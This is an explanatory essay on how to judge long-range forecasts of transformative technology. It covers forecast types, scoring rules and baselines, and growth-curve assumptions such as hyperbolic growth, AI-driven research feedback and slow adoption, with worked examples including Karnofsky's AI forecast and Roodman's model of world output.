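# How to evaluate long-range forecasts of transformative technology

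## What does it mean to evaluate a long-range forecast?

A long-range forecast is a statement about events at least ten years ahead. Governments have paid for long-range technology forecasts since at least the Second World War. The US National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), dates the modern practice to 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Karman surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and suggested what to research next. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to assist the Air Force, reported a survey asking participants which scientific breakthroughs they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years.

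At its simplest, evaluating a forecast means comparing it with what happened. For a long-range forecast, that comparison is often possible only long after the decisions that depended on the forecast, so people also want a way to judge it beforehand.

Many of the forecasts now debated concern AI, and two terms recur in them. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, though definitions vary. Transformative AI is mostly the looser term, because a system that sped up science enough could qualify while lacking many human abilities.

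Karnofsky also gave a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, by May 2036. The forecast is public and careful, but it is hard to grade. A 10% forecast hasn't failed if nothing transformative happens by 2036, and if something does, it's unclear how to score the forecast because "at least 10%" covers both 10% and 90%. People would also have to agree that transformative AI had arrived. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats that as an open problem, because nobody has settled what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

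### Four kinds of statement

People use the word "forecast" for several different things, and success means something different for each.

A dated prediction names an event or a quantity and a time. For example, Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1977 prediction that the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 would be 27 to 29 miles per gallon. The prediction is correct if the actual average falls in that range.

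A probability distribution over dates spreads the forecaster's belief across many years. A 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for 10%, as Karnofsky reports it, was 2024. Whether or not such machines arrived by then, the outcome could not have shown that answer wrong. A distribution does well when it puts a lot of weight near the true date, and a forecaster does well when their distributions do so consistently over many questions.

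Climate science relies on conditional projections, which have the form "if X, then Y". *Climate projection*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on an assumed path of emissions, which the world may or may not follow. If the world doesn't follow that path, the projection hasn't failed, because it hasn't been tested. The fair test is whether Y follows when X holds, or whether the model behind the projection gives the right Y when given the X that actually occurred. A forecaster whose Y fails to appear can always say that X was never quite met, so the condition needs resolution criteria (rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a thing happened) as much as the result does.

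A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. Each added detail makes the whole less likely to come true, so a detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and it makes little sense to score it as a single prediction. Its makers usually want it judged by its usefulness instead. *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009) reports that futurists tell clients that forecasts are tools for stimulating thought and that trying to get the future right is futile. Hines admits that clients tend to keep asking about the track record. Judged as a tool for thought, a scenario succeeds if it leads people to prepare for something they would otherwise have missed.

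Misreading what kind of claim a forecast makes can lead an evaluator to grade a correct forecast as wrong. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of old forecasts, finished in 2018, that in effect treated each one as a claim that some event would first occur around a certain year. One forecast, from 1987, was that 52% of working-age German women would have registered jobs in 1990. If the share had first reached 52% in 1985 and stayed there, the forecast would have been correct, but under the study's reading it would have been five years off.

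### Scoring probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for many yes-or-no questions. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability will occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days. It can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

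Scoring rules combine these qualities into one number. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2$$

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores in this form.

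Suppose three forecasters consider the same ten possible events, and seven of the events happen. All three think every event is more likely than not to happen, so each forecaster is right seven times out of ten.

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Share right | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Ben | 95% for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.273 | 0.935 |
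| Chloe | 90% for five events, which all happen; 55% for the other five, of which two happen | 7 of 10 | 0.136 | 0.412 |
| A coin | 50% for all ten | no call | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Ben's Brier score is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10, or about 0.27. The three confident misses make this worse than the 0.25 Ben would have scored by answering 50% every time. Ana, with the same hits and misses, scored better than 0.25.

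The Brier score also splits into parts that show why. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, credits the split to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973. The score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (which meteorologists call resolution), plus the uncertainty of the events themselves. When seven in ten events happen, the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Ana's miscalibration and discrimination are both zero, so her score is 0.21. Ben's miscalibration adds 0.0625, the square of the gap between 95% and 70%. Chloe's slight miscalibration adds 0.016, but her discrimination subtracts 0.09 because she separates sure things from toss-ups.

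Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their real belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this as $S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$, where $S(P,Q)$ is the penalty a forecaster expects for stating $P$ while believing $Q$. Not every rule is proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that hosts forecasting questions, gives the example of a naive rule whose score is the probability given to the correct answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters can do better by exaggerating.

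Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The logarithmic score punishes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. In Metaculus's figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score of a correct forecast by 0.009 and worsens that of a wrong one by 2.3. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, whereas the Brier penalty is at most 1 and has little effect on an average over many forecasts. For technologies where the unlikely outcome matters most, choosing between the two scores means deciding how heavily to penalize forecasters who dismissed that outcome.

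Distributions over dates need their own score, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for "it has happened by year x" over all x. Lower is better. For a single predicted date, the CRPS is the error in years, so someone who says 2040 for an event that comes in 2050 scores 10. Someone who puts half their belief on 2040 and half on 2060 scores 5, getting credit for admitting doubt. This puts single-date predictions and distributions on one scale. But the CRPS requires a distribution with a finite average date, so it can't score a forecaster who thinks the event may never happen. For its own date questions, Metaculus sets a range of years and treats anything beyond it as a yes-or-no question.

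None of these scores is very informative about a single forecast. Suppose Karnofsky had said exactly 10%, and a sceptic had said 1%. If transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2036, which both think far more likely, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, a difference too small to mean anything. If it does arrive, they score 0.81 and 0.98.

Grading a batch of long-range forecasts early, by counting only the questions that have already been settled, overstates the success of people who often predict "yes". This is because some questions can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030.

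### Why a score needs a baseline

Forecasters can build a good record by predicting only easy things. Muehlhauser's examples are predicting that world population will exceed five billion in ten years and, for perfect calibration, giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. So to evaluate forecasts, we need to compare them with a baseline, a simple rule that answers the same questions without effort or insight.

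Meteorologists learned in 1884 that a high percentage of correct forecasts does not by itself show skill. That year J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that 96.6% of them were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

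Finley did have some skill. Of the 100 tornado forecasts, 28 came true, while tornadoes occurred on under 2% of occasions overall, so a tornado was much more likely when Finley forecast one. Gilbert's rule never forecast a tornado. The percentage of correct answers was therefore a poor measure of skill, and Gilbert went on to propose a better one that subtracts the hits a random guesser would get.

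The modern version is the skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. A skill of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means a perfect forecast. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) works through ten real forecasts of rain, scored on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, which runs to 2 because it counts "rain" and "no rain" separately. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the skill was about 0.55. Brier noted that nobody knows the 30% in advance. A constant forecast of 20%, taken from past climate, would have scored 0.44.

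Weather records provide a baseline for rain forecasts, but choosing one for technology forecasts takes some thought. Muehlhauser suggests extending the earlier trend in a straight line, or polling broadly educated people at the time of the forecast. When a question has a fixed list of answers, the baseline can be random guessing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran long forecasting studies of political experts, could compare them with a "dart-throwing chimp" that picks each of three answers a third of the time. Metaculus uses a similar chance baseline, 50% for yes-or-no questions and a flat spread over the range for dates. The flat spread is a weak baseline for distant events because it depends on the range somebody happened to choose. A forecaster can beat a flat spread over 2030 to 2200 just by thinking that this century is more likely than the next.

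### Why old forecasts teach so little

Working for Open Philanthropy in 2019, Muehlhauser tried to grade past long-range forecasts to learn how far to trust new ones. He found it difficult to learn much of value, even though decades of these forecasts had already reached their target dates.

The main trouble is vague wording, as two of the forecasts show. One from 1972 predicted that the concentration of carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against measurements. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks how many services count as many, and whether a machine would qualify if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. The forecast is true or false depending on the answers.

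The full list has seven obstacles:

1. Many forecasts are too vague to judge.
2. Some precise ones are still uncheckable. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million people in 2000, but the available sources covered other years and left the graders guessing.
3. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, or used words like "likely" that different readers take very differently. Half right is a poor result at 90% confidence and a fine one at 50%.
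4. There is usually no baseline, so nobody can tell how hard the questions were.
5. Incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear. Often nobody planned to check the results, and some studies that did plan to used an improper scoring rule.
6. Where one method did beat another, the lack of a randomised trial or anything comparable makes it hard to say what caused the difference.
7. Past exercises may not resemble the forecasts one cares about now. Tetlock's questions came with careful wording and fixed answers; a grantmaker's staff often write theirs quickly and loosely.

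A forecaster starting today can deal with much of this list by writing a precise statement, attaching a probability, recording a baseline and appointing someone to check. Missing data is harder to prevent, since no one can promise that an agency will still publish the same statistic in 2045. Relevance may be the hardest problem for forecasts of transformative AI, which has few precedents.

Forecasters can also reduce vagueness by naming a judge and predicting the verdict. Open Philanthropy cites a Metaculus question on whether two groups working on "low-energy nuclear reactions" would produce fairly convincing evidence by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and a panel of three physicists would settle any disagreement. But the forecast becomes partly a forecast about the judges, who over thirty years may lose interest or die.

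Precise wording doesn't help much if the grading is loose. In 2009, Hines reviewed 107 forecasts for 2025, having been part of the team that made them, and gave one a more generous grade than most outside graders would have given. It said that energy use per person in advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines conceded that this would not happen on the trends of the time, but marked it "on track" because rising prices and a new sense of limits might still bring it about.

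### Outcome, reasoning and use

The discussion so far concerns whether a forecast matched what happened. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called this "quality" and distinguished it from "value", the benefit decision makers get from using the forecast. A prediction of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, an example from WMO, has high quality but hardly any value. Conversely, a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots may score badly and still help the person who writes the public forecast.

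The National Research Council goes further and treats a technology forecast as successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. Hines similarly argues that clients act at about the time they get a forecast, so in a sense its eventual accuracy doesn't matter. That seems too generous to forecasters. A vivid but mistaken forecast can influence how a lot of money is spent, and clients have little way of knowing whose forecasts to act on without some record of outcomes. The council's test also has its own version of the waiting problem, because nobody sees what would have happened without the forecast.

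People can examine a forecast's reasoning without waiting for the outcome. The council says to check whether the data are current, complete and relevant, who collected them and with what interest, whether the experts know the field, and whether they represent a range of views. It adds that good data can still produce a poor forecast if the method is wrong for them. Karnofsky scrutinized the AI surveys in this way, and suspected that respondents gave off-the-cuff answers without breaking the question into parts. People enthusiastic about AI may also have been more likely to take part. These doubts lower the weight the surveys deserve, whatever happens later. A single outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, because a well-reasoned forecast can miss and a lucky guess can get the year right.

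The outcome, reasoning and use of Karnofsky's own forecast are fairly easy to separate. The outcome stays open until 2036. The reasoning rested largely on private conversations that Karnofsky could not fully share, so outsiders had limited means to check it. The forecast was put to use immediately. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that without the 10% estimate, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area for Open Philanthropy, but a lower priority.

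## What assumptions about change can a forecast rest on?

Anyone who forecasts a technology thirty years ahead has to assume something about how it will change. This assumption can matter more than the data, because people who agree about the past can extrapolate from it very differently. Most forecasts rest on one or more of six assumptions: no change, steady growth, growth that levels off, growth that feeds on itself, a sudden break, or fast invention followed by slow adoption.

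### No change and steady growth

The assumption of no change is $x(t) = x_0$, where $x$ is the quantity of interest and $x_0$ is its value today. It makes sense when whatever kept the quantity steady is still there. Brier's constant 20% forecast of rain, for example, assumes that the climate stays the same.

The assumption of no change can hold for a very long time. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) recounts that after the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Someone who predicted each century that the record would stand would have been right nearly forty times in a row. A series of movements in one direction counts against the assumption if they are larger than the quantity's usual ups and downs.

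Steady exponential growth means that the quantity grows by the same percentage every year:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = gx, \qquad x(t) = x_0 \exp(gt)$$

Growth at a constant rate usually comes from reinvestment. If a fixed share of what exists goes into making more of it, the additions grow in proportion to the total. The conventional forecast for the world economy assumes this kind of growth. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) describes that forecast as growth settling this century at 2.5% a year or less. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, which gives the forecast some support.

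Theory supports steady growth less strongly than the historical record does. In the standard model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, growth stays constant because technology improves at a constant rate, which the model doesn't explain. Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argues that models of this type produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes it.

A doubling time that keeps getting shorter or longer is evidence against steady growth. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that an exponential curve fits world population quite well from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. If growth had continued at that rate, today's population would be about 0.2 billion, a fortieth of the actual number.

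### Growth that levels off

The mathematician Pierre Verhulst argued that exponential growth must slow down as resources run out. The logistic equation adds a ceiling, $K$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

While $x$ is far below the ceiling $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The quantity adds the most per year when it reaches half the ceiling, and then it slows, which gives the curve its S shape. The ceiling might be the number of possible customers or a physical limit on a material.

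The physicist Sergei Kapitza used an S-shaped curve, though not quite a logistic one, to forecast world population. According to Yakovenko, Kapitza predicted in 1996 that population would grow fastest around 2007. After growth had started to slow, Kapitza moved the date to 2000. The point of fastest growth on an S-curve is hard to predict because the early part of the curve contains so little information about the ceiling.

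Theory sometimes suggests a ceiling, but the theory can be wrong. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when cold enough. Grace recounts that physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin. A ceiling for one kind of material, engine or chip may not limit the capability people care about, because a different kind can start its own S-curve.

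Under the logistic equation, the percentage growth rate falls linearly as the quantity $x$ rises. Continued growth with no fall in that rate is evidence against saturation, or at least against a nearby ceiling, and growth past a supposed ceiling disproves that ceiling.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Sometimes a bigger quantity grows at a higher percentage rate. The general form is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a x^{1+e}$$

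where $e$ is the strength of the feedback (not the base of natural logarithms). The percentage growth rate is $a x^e$, so each doubling of $x$ multiplies it by $2^e$. When $e$ is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. When $e$ is above zero, the solution is

$$x(t) = \left(x_0^{-e} - aet\right)^{-1/e}$$

and $x$ reaches infinity at a finite time, $t_c = x_0^{-e}/(ae)$. This is hyperbolic growth.

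A quantity can become infinite by a particular date if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With $e = 1$, a starting value of 1 and initial growth of 10% a year, the quantity doubles in 5 years, again in 2.5, then in 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

The proposed mechanism for human history is a loop. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes it as more ideas leading to more output, then more people, then more ideas. In an example from Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again because everyone can use the same idea at once, so output rises to 4. People now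 have four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36.

### Three curves that start alike

Suppose a technology stands at 1 and is growing by 10% a year. One forecaster assumes exponential growth, another a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4, and a third hyperbolic growth with $e = 1$.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
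|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.97 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 30 | 3.79 | 20.1 | – |

After two years, the highest and lowest values differ by about 3%. Many technology measurements have errors larger than that, so two years of data would seem to support all three forecasts. By year 10 the hyperbolic curve has gone to infinity, while the other two are still fairly close to each other. By year 30 the exponential forecast is more than five times the logistic one.

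The curves' growth rates diverge sooner than their levels. In year 5 the hyperbolic quantity is growing by 20% a year, the exponential by 10% and the logistic by 8%. But a growth rate is a difference between two measurements, so measurement errors affect it more. Even someone who knew the curve was logistic would struggle to find the ceiling. With a ceiling of 40 instead of 4, the quantity would be 1.22 after two years and 14 after thirty.

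Longer records don't always solve the problem. Yakovenko describes work by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted hyperbolas to population data up to 2000. They set the date at which the curve reaches infinity to 2030, 2040 or 2050, and all three curves fit decently with small adjustments to the exponent. So a good fit to past data is weak evidence for a forecast, unless the rival curves fit badly.

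### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population and forecast that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, but the curve did fit the estimates. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the formula as 179 billion divided by t^0.99, where t is the number of years left until late 2026.

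Under this formula, the annual growth rate is roughly one divided by the years remaining, or about 1.7% in 1968. Roodman gives the actual rate as 2.1%, so an evaluator eight years after the forecast would have found population growing faster than it required. But the growth rate peaked that year and has since halved. The divergence from the forecast was clear by the late 1970s. For 2023, the formula gives around 50 billion people, but the actual population was 8.06 billion.

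Yakovenko suggests plotting $1/x$ to anticipate the divergence. If $e = 1$, then $1/x$ falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when $x$ becomes infinite. For world population, $1/x$ follows a fairly straight line from about 1800 to 2000 and then bends away from zero. Such a bend is good evidence against hyperbolic growth, and it appears decades before that date.

Nobody expected an infinite number of people, so it's unclear how much the failed forecast should count against the idea of feedback. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a fuller equation. The approximation holds only while the feedback term is small, so it breaks down as the infinite date approaches. The failure is therefore consistent with the mathematics, but the forecaster has no prediction for the years that matter most. A hyperbolic forecast needs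 to specify how far up the curve the quantity will go before something else determines its growth.

### Roodman's fit to world output

Population no longer grows hyperbolically, but world output still might, since people can put wealth into research instead of larger families. Roodman tested this with estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model adds two terms to the feedback equation, one for steady depreciation or appreciation and one for random shocks such as plagues. The effects of shocks persist, so a bad century delays later growth.

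The estimate of $e$ was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, well above zero, the value that corresponds to steady growth. When Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the fitted model, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. When run forward from 2019, the model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, give or take 16 years, and a probability of about $10^{-69}$ that output would never explode.

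Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, but takes the result as a sign that growth could speed up greatly, most plausibly through AI. The tiny probability depends on the equation being right, because the calculation leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, the model projected a collapse instead of an explosion.

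The predicted date depends on the data. Including three estimates from before 10,000 BCE moves it from 2047 to 2041. Ending the series in 2000 moves it to 2031, and also replacing the ancient figures with another economist's moves it to 2022, which has passed. The change from 2031 to 2047 is the most worrying, because nineteen more years of data delayed the predicted explosion by sixteen years, as one would expect if growth had stopped accelerating.

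Roodman found the same problem by backtesting, which means fitting a model only to earlier data and comparing its predictions with what followed. After a fit to data up to 1700, actual economic output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, while those since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low values should be scattered at random, but growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower.

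Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) raises a more basic objection, that most of the premodern data are too poor to show any pattern. One widely used set of population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seems to derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-running hyperbolic trend. If the transition was a one-off, the past gives much less reason to expect another acceleration.

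Replying in the discussion under the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are very noisy, and that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of 1 CE could remove the apparent acceleration. But throwing out bad data leaves the question open rather than favouring a single transition. A model with separate growth eras also has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better, but Christiano thought it fitted the more reliable data since 1500 badly.

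In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman points out that Garfinkel mostly tests whether $e$ equals 1, whereas any value above zero eventually leads to infinity. Roodman also concedes that growth may well accelerate in episodes, all of which may be in the past.

The objections seem strong enough to rule out using 2047 as a forecast. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog post, suggests that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have predicted infinity around the early twenty-first century. Roodman's simulations don't support such a precise date. Of the simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others still hadn't by 5000 CE. The objections don't undermine the more modest point that steady growth is also an assumption, and that it has failed at least once over the long run.

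### When AI speeds up AI research

The feedback loop behind past growth depended partly on people, who take about twenty years to grow up. If AI systems could do research, including research on AI, better AI would increase research effort, which would lead to better AI. Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume this feedback.

Whether it leads to acceleration depends on the returns to research. Let $A$ be the level of AI, measured by how much useful work it does on a given stock of computers, and let $R$ be the total research effort. A common form in growth economics is

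$$\frac{dA}{dt} = a R^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, $\varphi$, measures how past progress affects new progress. If $\varphi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

As long as humans do the research, $R$ depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the equation becomes

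$$\frac{dA}{dt} = a A^{\lambda + \varphi}$$

This is the feedback equation with $e = \lambda + \varphi - 1$. Growth accelerates only if $\lambda + \varphi$ is greater than 1, which means that each doubling of AI's ability has to speed up research more than it raises the difficulty of the next doubling.

For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\varphi$ is 0.5, then $e$ is 0.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%. If $\varphi$ is only 0.2, then $e$ is −0.2, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%. Progress would then keep slowing even though AI was doing all the research and steadily improving. The size of $e$ matters as well as its sign. Starting from growth of 10% a year, the model reaches infinity in ten years if $e$ is 1 and in a century if $e$ is 0.1.

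The calculation assumes that nothing else limits research. Suppose instead that research effort depends equally on AI and on computing power for experiments, $C$, so that $R = A^{0.5}C^{0.5}$. If the stock of chips stays the same, the condition becomes $\lambda/2 + \varphi > 1$. The first example, with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\varphi = 0.5$, now gives 0.8, so progress no longer accelerates.

Accelerating growth could return if better AI earned money that paid for more chips. Roodman makes this argument for the whole economy. If doubling labour and capital doubles output, then doubling technology as well more than doubles it, so the inputs together have increasing returns. Under plausible values, this can accelerate growth even while the returns to research itself are falling. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own progress should say whether this would happen through better software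 alone or also through chips, factories and investment, because different evidence bears on each.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners revise long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. That is a useful trigger, but the share alone doesn't determine whether progress will keep accelerating. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go twice as fast and stay at that speed until AI took over more of the work.

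A better test compares the share of research that is automated with the pace of results. One measure of that pace is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. It would count against the feedback assumption if AI did a growing share of the research for several years, computing power kept growing, and algorithmic progress continued at the same yearly rate. Faster progress would support the assumption, provided that the laboratories hadn't also hired more people or bought more chips.

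### Sudden breaks

A forecaster may expect a jump that doesn't fit any smooth curve, where $x$ follows its old trend until date $T$ and then rises abruptly by $J$. The jump could come from a new physical effect, a huge project, or crossing a threshold that lets one technology replace another.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020, looked for such jumps in 38 technology trends. The researchers measured a break by how many years early the progress came:

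$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{old value}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

For example, suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. It is now 800. At the old rate, that increase of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the break is 95 years.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one break of ten years or more, and fifteen had one of at least a hundred. Many of these breaks came from trends so patchy that it was hard to know what to expect next. Ten events produced a break of over a hundred years that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

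These figures overstate how common breaks are, because the researchers chose trends where they thought they would find some. Even so, the average was only 0.001 large, clear breaks per trend per year. At that rate, a single trend would have about a 3% chance of such a break during a thirty-year forecast. Long ancient periods with little data may pull the average down, so 3% is at best a rough starting point. Two AI trends in the survey had no break of ten years or more: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a competition in 2012. However, the image recognition trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

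Whether something counts as a break depends on the measure and on the assumed curve. The 1858 cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it came about 400 years early. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve it was only 11 or 13 years early. Ship size, like population, then stopped following its hyperbola. The curve implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, but by many measures no one built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for some forty years.

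Some breaks happen when steady progress crosses a threshold. Grace explains that aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they managed it in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace thinks someone watching the speed of rockets could have foreseen a similar jump with missiles. This suggests asking anyone who forecasts a break which threshold they have in mind and how far away it is.

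A break can also change the rate of progress afterwards. Roodman recounts that the economist Robin Hanson modelled world output as a series of exponential eras, each much faster than the last, and suggested in 2000 that the economy in the next era would double in a matter of days. Ten years without a break are only weak evidence against such a forecast, because it gives no reason to expect the break in any particular year. Progress continuing at the old pace after the supposed threshold had been crossed would be stronger evidence.

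### Fast invention, slow adoption

All the curves so far describe a single quantity, but an invention and its effects can follow different ones. If an invention gives each user a benefit $b$, and $s(t)$ is the share of possible users who have adopted it, then the average benefit is

$$y(t) = b \cdot s(t)$$

Adoption can't exceed 100%, so the share of adopters, $s$, is often roughly logistic. Suppose a machine doubles the output of any factory that uses it. If 1% of factories have it at first and the logistic rate $r$ is 0.2 a year, average output after ten years will be only about 7% above its level before the machine. Half the factories will have the machine after 23 years.

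Electricity is the standard example of a long delay between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient (History News Network). David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that the amount American factories produced with a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

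Much of the delay came from existing factories, which were designed for steam or water power and didn't pay to scrap while they still worked. Many owners added electric motors that turned the old shafts, with each motor driving a group of machines. The large gains came when firms built new plants and gave each machine its own motor. They could then use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electricity also became cheaper after about 1914, as large power stations replaced small ones. Electric motors supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The formula above doesn't include the growth in the benefit to each user as firms learned to reorganize.

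David and Wright warn against attributing the productivity surge to electricity alone. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and kept their workers longer. Without these changes, the surge might have been smaller or come later. So the electrification lag isn't a standard delay to add to forecasts about other technologies.

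Forecasts about AI often contain a lag of this sort. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Slow adoption may not explain the whole 69-year gap, since respondents can give quite different dates when a question is asked another way.

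Forecasters can easily misuse this assumption by saying, whenever a technology fails to deliver, that the benefits are still on their way. To prevent this, they should predict what share of people or firms will use the technology by a given date, and how much users who have fully reorganized will benefit. If those users gain nothing, waiting for everyone else to adopt won't help. If benefits appear across the economy within a few years, the assumed lag was too long. David and Wright found that in the 1920s, the productivity of capital rose more in industries that had electrified more, and that this link grew stronger over the decade.

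## Do typologies of forecasts help in judging them?

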